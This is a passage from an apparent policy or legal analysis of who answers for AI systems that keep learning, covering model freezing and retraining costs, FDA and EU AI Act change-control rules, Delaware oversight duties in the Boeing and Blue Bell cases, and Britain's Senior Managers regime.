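The agency chose not to use online learning, in which a model keeps learning from incoming data. A team leader at the laboratory said that staff trained a model to a certain level and accepted that "it will not become smart until we retrain it". They wanted to keep control of the training data, because a model that learns from whatever arrives can pick up biases or accidental patterns that do not hold in later cases.

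The decision meant that data scientists and case workers had to meet regularly to review each model's performance, examine new kinds of incoming data, and retrain the model if they judged it necessary. Asatiani and colleagues call the process time-consuming, but they do not estimate the hours it took or how much accuracy the models lost between sessions.

A case worker with little technical background said that he understood a model much better after training it himself in the sessions and seeing the results. The sessions also showed staff that they wanted different things from the models. The company registration team hoped for warnings about problems it had not thought of, while other departments wanted to find more cases exactly like one they already knew. One of the registration team's case workers objected that searching for known kinds of cases would not work for long. Years earlier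 the agency had found a lot of fraud among bakeries, but by the time of the interviews the fraudsters were selling flowers or making computers.

Much of this benefit came from people reviewing the models together, which the agency could also have arranged for a model that learned continuously. But retraining gave them a reason to meet, and a company that automates its updates may find it easy to cancel review meetings if nothing depends on them.

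The study shows that an organisation can work with frozen models, but not how much safer they are, because Asatiani and colleagues did not compare them with versions that kept learning or follow their long-term effects. They also studied a single public agency whose purposes were already fixed by law, so they saw no discussion of function envelopes. A company under competitive pressure might find it harder to accept models that learn only when staff retrain them.

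Human review is also easier in some businesses than in others. If a loan officer needed five minutes to check each score, 1,000 applications a day would take about 83 hours, a day's work for 11 people. Asatiani and colleagues themselves advise organisations to try hard to find an interpretable model before building an envelope around an opaque one. Several models often perform about equally well, and one of them may be simple enough to understand.

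### When a frozen system goes stale

The main argument against freezing a model is that it can no longer adapt when fraud changes. In the bakery example, a frozen model will keep flagging bakeries after the fraudsters have moved to another trade.

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same difficulty in medical AI. A regulator that has found a system safe can allow the manufacturer to sell only that "locked" version, or an "adaptive" one that keeps learning. It argues that this distinction misses the central risks, which include concept drift, covariate shift and instability.

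Freezing a system's weights does not protect it from concept drift or covariate shift. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. After a factory closes, for example, a missed payment may be less useful for predicting whether a borrower will repay in the long run. In covariate shift, the system starts to receive different kinds of cases, as when a lender expands into a region with many farmers. Freezing also does not fix an unstable model, in which small differences in input can produce very different results.

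Babic and colleagues, quoted in *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* (Technology Networks), warn that subtle updates to learning systems, which people often fail to recognise, can lead to large and costly mistakes, as can new types of data. They recommend continuously monitoring how a system works as its surroundings change. Engineers who freeze a network are therefore still responsible for noticing when it is out of date.

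How often they should retrain it depends on how quickly it declines and what retraining costs. Suppose the lender scores 30,000 applications a month, and each month without retraining adds 0.1 percentage points to the network's error rate. After $t$ months, it makes $30t$ additional wrong decisions a month. If each costs the lender and the applicant €500 between them, the additional errors cost €$15{,}000t$ a month. If retraining and testing cost €30,000 each time, and the supplier retrains every $T$ months, the average monthly cost in euros is

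$$C(T) = \frac{30{,}000}{T} + \frac{15{,}000\,T}{2}.$$

This monthly cost is lowest when $T = 2$, at €30,000. It would be €37,500 with retraining every month and €50,000 with retraining every six months. A network that kept learning could save at most €30,000 a month compared with a frozen one retrained every two months, even if it never went stale and cost nothing to test. The executives can compare that figure with what the network earns before they decide that freezing is unacceptable.

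A real network would decline less steadily. A factory closure could make it outdated within a week, so the engineers need authority to retrain it early. In other businesses, freezing can cost far more, as Feuerriegel's study of maintenance models at Bosch suggests.

Freezing the system would also only slow the loop that kept scores low in the town whose factory had closed, because each retraining would still lack evidence from the town. The lender could break the loop by approving a small random share of applicants who score just below the limit and seeing how many repay.

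### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have developed a compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn freely. The developer describes future changes before release and may then make them without a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews this plan as part of the application to sell the device.

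A manufacturer of heart monitors, for instance, might plan to retrain its model on data from new hospitals and promise to release a new version only if it detects at least 95 per cent of irregular heartbeats in a fixed set of recordings. Such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). The FDA finalized the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* points out that some changes still require a new application.

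The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring. A provider, usually the company that developed the system, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Under *Article 43*(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

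Most of this has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. The regulation replaced paragraph 3 of Article 43 but left the rule on learning systems unchanged. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on what counts as a substantial modification.

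In the United States, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas in Europe, under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own assessment, without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define what the first assessment covers. A provider might therefore try to declare in advance that scores "will adapt to repayment behaviour", which would cover almost anything the network could learn. Its board should insist on a narrower plan that states which results may change and by how much, how the engineers will measure the changes, and who stops the learning if they exceed the limit.

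Even a precise plan can overlook effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The supplier of the first system updates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. It would be unfair to hold its developers responsible if nobody had told them about the update. A good plan would list every system that uses the updated system's results and give the developers of those systems time to test them with the new version.

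The AI Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Approving a random share of low-scoring applicants could be one such measure. A company may need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to find out whether a loop is harming a group. The Digital Omnibus added an article that allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only where other data would not be enough.

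### General-purpose models

Envelopes are harder to build for a general-purpose model, which people can use for anything from summarising a contract to writing software. Robbins acknowledged that his requirements would exclude a general AI, whose tasks, inputs and outputs have no fixed limits, but in 2019 he thought such a machine was still far off. Companies now sell models that handle a very wide range of tasks, so his exclusion covers much more than he expected.

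Developers can still put an envelope around a particular use of such a model. A supplier using one to summarise loan applications could give it only the applicant's file and prevent it from sending emails or changing scores. Robbins describes a 2018 case in which an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled home assistant, misheard a couple's private conversation as a series of commands and sent a recording of it to the husband's employee. If the device had been unable to send recordings, mishearing the couple would have done little harm.

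Limiting a model's tools does not limit what it writes. All of AlphaGo's possible moves are harmless, but a summary written by a model can leave out the one fact that would have secured a loan. A company that buys a general-purpose model also has little influence over the model's original training data.

Function envelopes are weak too, because employees can change what they use the model for without changing the software. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. The human resources department first uses it to summarise job applications, and some employees later use it to compare candidates systematically. An AI agent could also contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody had chosen for it. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment based on a defined purpose, so regulators have no baseline for judging later changes.

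Developers can answer for a general-purpose model that does one narrow job with fixed weights, a fixed memory and few tools. If a company lets such a model learn from all its users across all their tasks, the developers cannot set useful limits in advance, so senior management should answer for the decision to let it learn.

### Freezing, bounded learning and open learning compared

In the table, bounded learning means that a system goes on learning within an operating envelope, while open learning has no such limits.

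| | Performance | Cost | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, with periodic retraining | Declines as the world changes and recovers after retraining | Staff time for each retraining, and errors in between | Developers, if they have the time and staff to notice decline and retrain |
| Bounded learning | Follows changes in the world, but only within the limits | Building the limits, testing updates and often running a second version | Developers, if they can enforce the limits and stop the learning |
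| Open learning | Can adapt fastest, but can also deteriorate without warning | Low at first, apart from monitoring, but potentially very high after an unnoticed fault | Senior management, unless developers are free to stop the learning at any time |

Freezing seems the best choice for credit scoring, where repayments arrive slowly. Bounded learning would suit the factory's maintenance system better, since new production lines keep changing what the system has to recognise. Engineers could let the system learn to give additional warnings but not to suppress any that the last tested version would give. With that limit, it would have kept flagging the fault that injured the operator. The factory would have to carry out unnecessary inspections whenever the older version gave a false warning. If the supplier's executives removed the limit to save the factory that expense, they would have to justify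 the decision to the safety regulator.

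## What company law requires of directors and officers

Executives who let an AI system keep learning, and the directors who appointed them, can be liable under US company law for failing to watch for harm, even if they did not cause it, but only in extreme cases. Most of this law comes from Delaware, where two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, and from its Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how companies are run.

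Directors and officers owe the duty of oversight to their company, not to the people its products injure, who have to bring their own claims. A board rarely sues its own members, so shareholders may sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. If they win, the money goes to the company.

### How the duty developed

In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors did not have to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. The modern duty comes from a case about Caremark, a health-services company that allegedly broke laws against paying doctors to refer patients on the government's health programmes. After a four-year investigation the company paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing the violations. The two sides settled for modest changes to the company's supervision and no damages. William Allen, the Court of Chancery's chief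 judge, approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), because the directors appeared to have stayed informed and the claims against them were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has an adequate reporting system.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Employees of the bank AmSouth had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The directors won, because they had set up a reasonable reporting system even though it failed in this case. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, quotes the test from *Stone*. Directors are liable only if they did one of two things:

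- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- They had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so could not learn of problems that needed their attention.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their duty. The court in *Stone* therefore treated the failure as disloyalty to the company, not carelessness. The difference matters because Delaware lets companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

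For years this seemed to protect any board that had some kind of compliance programme. Then three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but none appeared in the board's minutes (VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to go ahead. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell had complied with some food regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to try to oversee it.

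In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe a duty of oversight similar to that of directors, partly because a board depends on its officers for information. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, who had been McDonald's global head of personnel. According to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, his job was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace", and shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only her own area, so a head of engineering would have to report that nobody could explain a network's changes, but a finance director usually would not.

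The court dismissed the McDonald's suit in March 2023 (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). The case established a duty for officers, but none of them had to pay damages because the board had tried to improve the company's culture.

### What unpredictability changes

Releasing a system that nobody can predict does not by itself breach the duty. Delaware's judges distinguish the risk of breaking the law from ordinary business risk, which they leave to directors' judgement. In a 2022 case about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, the Court of Chancery treated how much effort to put into security as a business matter, because no law required a particular level of protection. It added that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. How much testing to pay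 for before a network starts learning would often be a business matter too.

But directors cannot use unpredictability as an excuse for ignoring a warning. Suppose the supplier of the credit-scoring network is a Delaware company with American customers, and its board receives a report that the network refuses Black applicants far more often than white applicants with the same repayment records. US law forbids racial discrimination in lending, so the directors can see that they must act even if they do not know how the network learned to do this.

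If the directors instead read a report that the network gives low scores to everyone in the town whose factory closed, and decided to do nothing, a Delaware court would probably call that only a poor business decision, since turning away creditworthy people because of where they live may be unfair and unprofitable without being illegal. The rule that accountability follows control could still require the supplier's executives to explain themselves.

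### Why shareholders seldom win

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and later judges have often repeated the phrase. Shareholders have to show bad faith, because even gross negligence is not enough, and they usually have to do so in detail before they can question witnesses. They must also convince the court that so many directors face a serious risk of liability that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue.

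Much therefore depends on the documents that shareholders can obtain from the company beforehand. In the first Boeing suit, they received more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that Delaware has since passed legislation restricting this access in response to the growing number of oversight claims.

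The warnings must also resemble the harm that followed, which could be especially hard to show when a system keeps learning. If engineers warn in March that the network treats towns differently, and in September it starts to refuse people with foreign names, the directors can argue that the March warning concerned another problem. A general warning that nobody can predict what the network will do next might not count, because Delaware courts do not treat general risks as warnings of a specific disaster.

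Some suits have nevertheless led to large settlements after judges refused to dismiss them. Bloomberg Government mentions settlements of $111 million in a case about suspicious opioid shipments by the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million in one about Meta's handling of users' data. In February 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first of these claims to reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written in April, shortly after the trial ended, described a victory for the directors as highly probable, although their evidence about the company's reporting had surprised the court.

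### The Boeing 737 MAX

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, prosecutors charged a pilot on the company's technical staff, and shareholders sued its directors. The following account of the aircraft's development comes from the shareholders' complaint, which Zurn (2021) had to accept as true at that stage of *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

In 2011 Boeing's board approved a 737 with larger engines to compete with a new Airbus. The engines' position made the aircraft tend to pitch up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS depended on a single sensor of a type known to fail. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that could detect false readings, but managers rejected it because it would cost more and require more pilot training. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also activate at low speeds. Its analysts found the result could be catastrophic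 if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, on pilot training. Boeing pressed him hard to secure a short course on a tablet computer, without expensive time in a simulator. In November 2016 he texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. The FAA approved the short course and left MCAS out of its final report. The manuals for pilots at US airlines did not describe MCAS either. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. MCAS had pushed the aircraft down in both cases.

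A federal grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on six counts of fraud, two of which were dropped before trial, FlightGlobal reported. A Texas jury acquitted him of the other four in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation, according to Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. His defence was that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. One juror called the affair more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", *Flying* magazine reported. Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

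The verdict means only that prosecutors failed to convince the jury of fraud, not that Forkner knew nothing. If his defence was true, he lacked control in the sense used for AI systems, because he could influence what pilots learned about MCAS but did not understand how it had changed.

The shareholders sued over what the directors had failed to find out. In September 2021 Zurn ruled that the suit could go ahead under both parts of the test. Before the first crash, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors had no regular time to discuss it, and the company's internal safety review had no way of reporting to them. A senior manager at the factory had warned his superiors that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but the warning did not reach the board.

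After the Lion Air crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week to write to the directors, and told them that the aircraft was safe. Their first call about the crash was optional. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they formally decided to delay any investigation. The second crash came weeks later. Zurn held that the first crash was a warning the directors should have heeded, and that press reports about MCAS had given them reason to question Muilenburg's assurances.

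The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the posts of chief executive and chair.

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to bring those claims itself. She also let stand the board's decision to allow Muilenburg to retire with about $38.6 million in shares he had not yet fully earned, since the directors could reasonably have wanted to avoid a public dispute. Muilenburg still faced the oversight claim as a director, but most of the executives between Forkner and the board who had set the engineers' budgets and deadlines did not. Under the rule that accountability follows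 control, those executives would have had to explain themselves before anyone else.

### The second Boeing suit

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and never replaced them. Nobody on duty the day they removed the bolts had experience opening a door plug, and nobody recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026.

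Since the first case, the directors had begun discussing aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the board had received and called nearly all of them warnings. Zurn thought this approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports were about business risks such as an inexperienced workforce, and others were unrelated to the missing bolts. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, add that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

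The two rulings show that a board's records matter a great deal, but also that the law requires little of a board that is paying attention. Boeing's reports for 2022 and 2023 described employees wrongly certifying that they had completed manufacturing steps. Managers had investigated the causes and introduced training, but by their own account the problem had not meaningfully improved. Zurn still saw no warning that required the board to act, because managers were working on the problem. A safety regulator could reasonably ask why the directors had tolerated the lack of progress for so long.

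### Criminal liability for executives who could have prevented a violation

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, a separate rule of US criminal law, comes closer to the argument about control. It allows a court to convict an executive of certain public-health offences if her position gave her the power to prevent or correct the violation, even when she took no part in it and did not know about it.

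The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a Buffalo company that bought, relabelled and resold drugs. It shipped some that were mislabelled or below standard. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that the law could put the burden on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", since customers had no way to protect themselves.

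In *United States v. Park* (1975), the court applied the doctrine to a far larger company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. The FDA had found rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971. Park asked his staff about Baltimore and learned that the local vice-president was dealing with it. Inspectors later found that conditions there had improved but rodents remained. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had not done so. The earlier problems in Philadelphia had also given him reason to doubt that the same arrangements would work in Baltimore.

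Park could have defended himself by producing evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Prosecutors would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to do so. The court expected "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from executives, but it did not expect them to do the impossible.

| | Delaware's duty of oversight | Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Rule that accountability follows control |
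|---|---|---|---|
| When leaders answer | They knowingly failed to set up a reporting system or ignored its warnings | They had the power to prevent or correct an offence and did not | Developers lacked the conditions for control |
| What excuses them | An honest attempt at oversight, even a poor one | Being powerless to prevent or correct the offence | Developers had the conditions for control, and managers can explain the support they gave |
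| What they face | Damages, payable to the company | A fine or prison | Questions from a forum, and possible consequences |

Under both the doctrine and the rule for AI systems, responsibility starts from what a person could have done, not from what she understood. Park did not need to know anything about rodents to order a better cleaning programme. The doctrine and the rule differ in severity. It seems fair to require an explanation from an executive who neither caused nor knew about a harm, but imprisoning her is much harder to justify. The doctrine is easier to defend when the penalty is small, as Park's was, or when the executive had earlier warnings.

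The responsible corporate officer doctrine covers only some industries. It grew out of the law on food, drugs and medical devices, and has spread to some environmental offences. Blue Bell's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the company's listeria outbreak and paid a fine, while shareholders pursued the same failure separately. No equivalent offence covers a neural network that gives creditworthy people low scores.

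### A stricter duty in Germany

German law is harder than Delaware law on leaders who were merely careless. Members of a company's management board must take the care of a prudent manager, and if the company sues them, they have to prove that they did. In 2013 a court in Munich ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of Siemens, to pay the company €15 million because he had not ensured an adequate system for preventing bribery. He later settled for €2.5 million. A German executive who let a network learn without adequate tests would therefore have to show that she had been careful, whereas in Delaware the shareholders would have to show that she had acted in bad faith.

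### What the records of a learning system would have to show

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about an AI system that keeps learning. Most shareholder suits over AI allege that companies exaggerated what their products could do, which concerns honesty towards investors. Boeing's MCAS is a useful precedent because it was automated software that injured people who had no say in its use. However, it did not learn. Boeing's engineers changed it deliberately and could have told the board exactly how.

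If a company's only product is a credit-scoring network, a court could well regard the lawfulness of the scores as mission critical, as food safety was for Blue Bell. The company's directors would then need evidence that they had tried to oversee it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign clear responsibility for such risks, maintain effective ways of reporting problems upwards and correcting them, and keep records made at the time.

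The board minutes should begin with the decision to let the network learn. They should record which harms the engineers thought possible, what the engineers could not predict, why the board did not choose a version that would not keep learning, and who could stop the learning. Minutes that record only that the directors "discussed AI risk" would resemble Boeing's old slides, where the company called safety an "enduring value" without describing any discussion of it.

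The board should receive reports on the network on fixed dates, not just when the chief executive thinks they are needed. The reports should include bad news, such as changes in the scores that nobody forecast and differences in refusal rates between racial groups. Each report should state which version of the network it describes and whether that version's faults remain in the current one.

The records should show how a warning passed from the engineer who raised it to the person who decided what to do. Suppose an engineer asks for a test that compares refusals between racial groups, and the head of engineering turns her down to save a month. If he never tells the board, the directors may have a defence, provided they had set up a reporting system that should have brought them the request. He may himself be in breach of duty if he knew the network was probably causing illegal refusals. If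 he tells the board and it does nothing, the directors are in a much weaker position.

The lender's board has a duty too. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) describes a recent ruling that directors' oversight duties concern compliance inside their own company, not misconduct by third parties. The lender's directors might therefore not have to detect wrongdoing at the supplier, but they do have to monitor whether the lender refuses applicants lawfully, because those refusals are the lender's own conduct.

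The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), which advises companies, says that a properly documented effort in good faith remains a "bulwark" against liability. Its advice is about how directors can avoid losing in court, and a board could follow all of it and still let a harmful network run for years. An investigator reading a board's records should therefore look for decisions that changed because of a report, such as a postponed release or a larger testing budget. If the same problem appears in four reports in a row, she should ask why the directors let the system keep learning.

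The responsible corporate officer doctrine would also apply to the executives of a company that makes heart monitors. If a monitor kept learning until it no longer met the conditions on which the FDA had cleared it, selling it could be an offence. If the chief executive could have frozen the software or stopped the sales, she could not defend herself by saying that nobody had foreseen the change. A chief AI officer with no authority to do either might be able to plead powerlessness, but that defence would not help the chief executive who had denied him the authority.

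## Naming the responsible senior manager in advance

After a failure, everyone who might have to answer for it has a reason to describe their own job narrowly. The supplier's head of engineering can say that the head of sales chose the release date, the head of sales can say that engineering approved it, and the chief executive can say that she delegated the matter to both. A company can prevent much of this argument by writing down, before release, which executive will answer for what. British regulators have required banks to keep such records since 2016, and their system is now the most developed of its kind.

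### How Britain's Senior Managers regime works

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Two regulators run the regime: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. In their original proposal, the FCA and PRA (2014) wanted individuals to take more responsibility for their actions, and wanted both firms and regulators to be able to hold them to account more easily. The regime now covers most financial firms.

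A firm needs a regulator's approval for each person who holds a senior post, such as chief executive or head of risk, and writes a statement of responsibilities for each of them. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together, which should reveal any activity that nobody answers for.

Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

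- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the firm broke it.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or end it.

Politicians argued most about who should have to prove the third point. A 2013 law would have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before it could be used against anyone, so the regulator must now prove that they did not take such steps. Britain is therefore stricter than Delaware, where shareholders must show bad faith, but more lenient than Germany, where executives must prove that they were careful.

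Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, two of these require them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and that it complies with the regulators' requirements. Firms have to report breaches.

"Reasonable steps" depend on the person's position. The factors in the FCA's guidance include what a manager knew or ought to have known, how she delegated and supervised work, and whether she arranged an orderly handover. If the credit-scoring network refused people unlawfully, the FCA could ask whether the lender's executive knew that the scores kept changing, who could stop them from changing, and what she did when somebody warned her. It would not expect her to have read the network's weights. The FCA's questions would be close to those a regulator would ask under the rule about control.

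A regulator can use the regime's duty of responsibility only if the firm has broken a requirement, so harm alone is not enough. The regime applies to the lender, a financial firm, but not to the software company that built the network. The software company could still copy the method, just as the FCA, which is not a bank, applies the regime's principles to its own senior staff.

### Few cases, and limited evidence of effects

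In the regime's first seven years, the regulators publicly fined only two senior managers for breaking the conduct rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that the bank was treating as a whistleblower's. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance and set the fine at £1.1 million in a second case, over a misleading letter that Barclays sent the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

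The other early case is more relevant to AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. A sister company had built and run the system with the help of many subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure TSB kept checking whether this supplier could do the work. It also found that he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without asking enough about the basis for that assurance.

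A lender that buys a learning network is in a similar position. To defend herself, its executive would need to have asked what the supplier had tested, on which version, and what had changed since. She could not rely on a letter from the supplier calling the network safe.

None of these cases used the duty of responsibility itself, although Abarca's depended on the same phrase, "reasonable steps". The small number of cases could mean either that managers have become more careful or that regulators find individuals hard to pursue.

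Surveys suggest that the regime has changed behaviour. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a large majority of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. But firms had a reason to give their own regulator a favourable answer, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. The evidence is therefore better on whether managers take their duties seriously than on whether customers come to less harm.

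The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* also found that many managers said they were worried about what "reasonable steps" meant in their business. They were reluctant to describe good practice themselves and tended to want more guidance from the FCA. Some firms were also using the responsibilities map for unintended purposes.

### What the regulator expects on AI

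Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that the British regime has no set responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide who holds it. It also notes that a manager in charge of credit applications could answer for results that AI tools now help to produce, and that widespread use of AI could involve the duties of many managers at once. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends assigning four tasks clearly: approving each use of AI, managing the risks of models and data, overseeing outside suppliers, and keeping services running. If four people hold these tasks, each might assume that another is watching what the network learns. The lender should add a fifth task, deciding whether to let the network keep learning, and give it to one person.

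In January 2026 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to review how AI might change retail finance. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about pricing models, reports his observation that the existing rules assumed models that rarely change, behave predictably and have clearly identifiable people answering for them. The blog argues that none of these assumptions holds for a pricing model retrained every month on data that partly comes from other companies. They fit a network that updates itself every five hours even less well.

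Mills published his final report on 6 July, with seven main recommendations, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). He left the regime in place. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that nobody who responded to the review had argued for changing its accountability model. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to an earlier consultation also thought the regime was sufficient for AI. Firms have little reason to ask for stricter duties, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the duties are adequate.

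Mills was more cautious about systems that act with little human involvement. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that people generally consider the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but that greater autonomy raises the question of how to apply it. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this, and that firms prove good results by monitoring their systems continuously instead of validating them once. A single approval before release would then be a poor defence for the lender. But CMS's *The Mills Review* still describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

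In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports failings at more than 200 companies and quotes lawyers warning that enforcement could follow.

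David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A week later the FCA issued an update on AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, but that reminder does not explain what the managers have to do.

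Rundle's complaint is fair, since a manager cannot easily plan for a standard she will learn only from an enforcement case. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, reported that some of its members wanted worked examples, particularly for cases with several suppliers or unregulated technology companies. The lender's network would make a good example. But managers were asking what "reasonable steps" meant long before they had to apply it to AI, and no list of examples will cover everything a network might learn. A firm can reduce the uncertainty itself by recording in advance what it thinks a careful manager would do, and then showing that its own manager did it.

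### What AI laws require of management

Laws written specifically for AI say less about individual managers than the British regime does.

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system that includes an accountability framework. The framework must set out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every other part of the quality management system, including testing, data, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. The supplier of the credit-scoring network would have to write one by 2 December 2027, the postponed deadline for credit scoring. Article 17 does not specify which executive must answer or what happens to her if she fails, so a supplier could assign most of the work to people far below the board and still comply.

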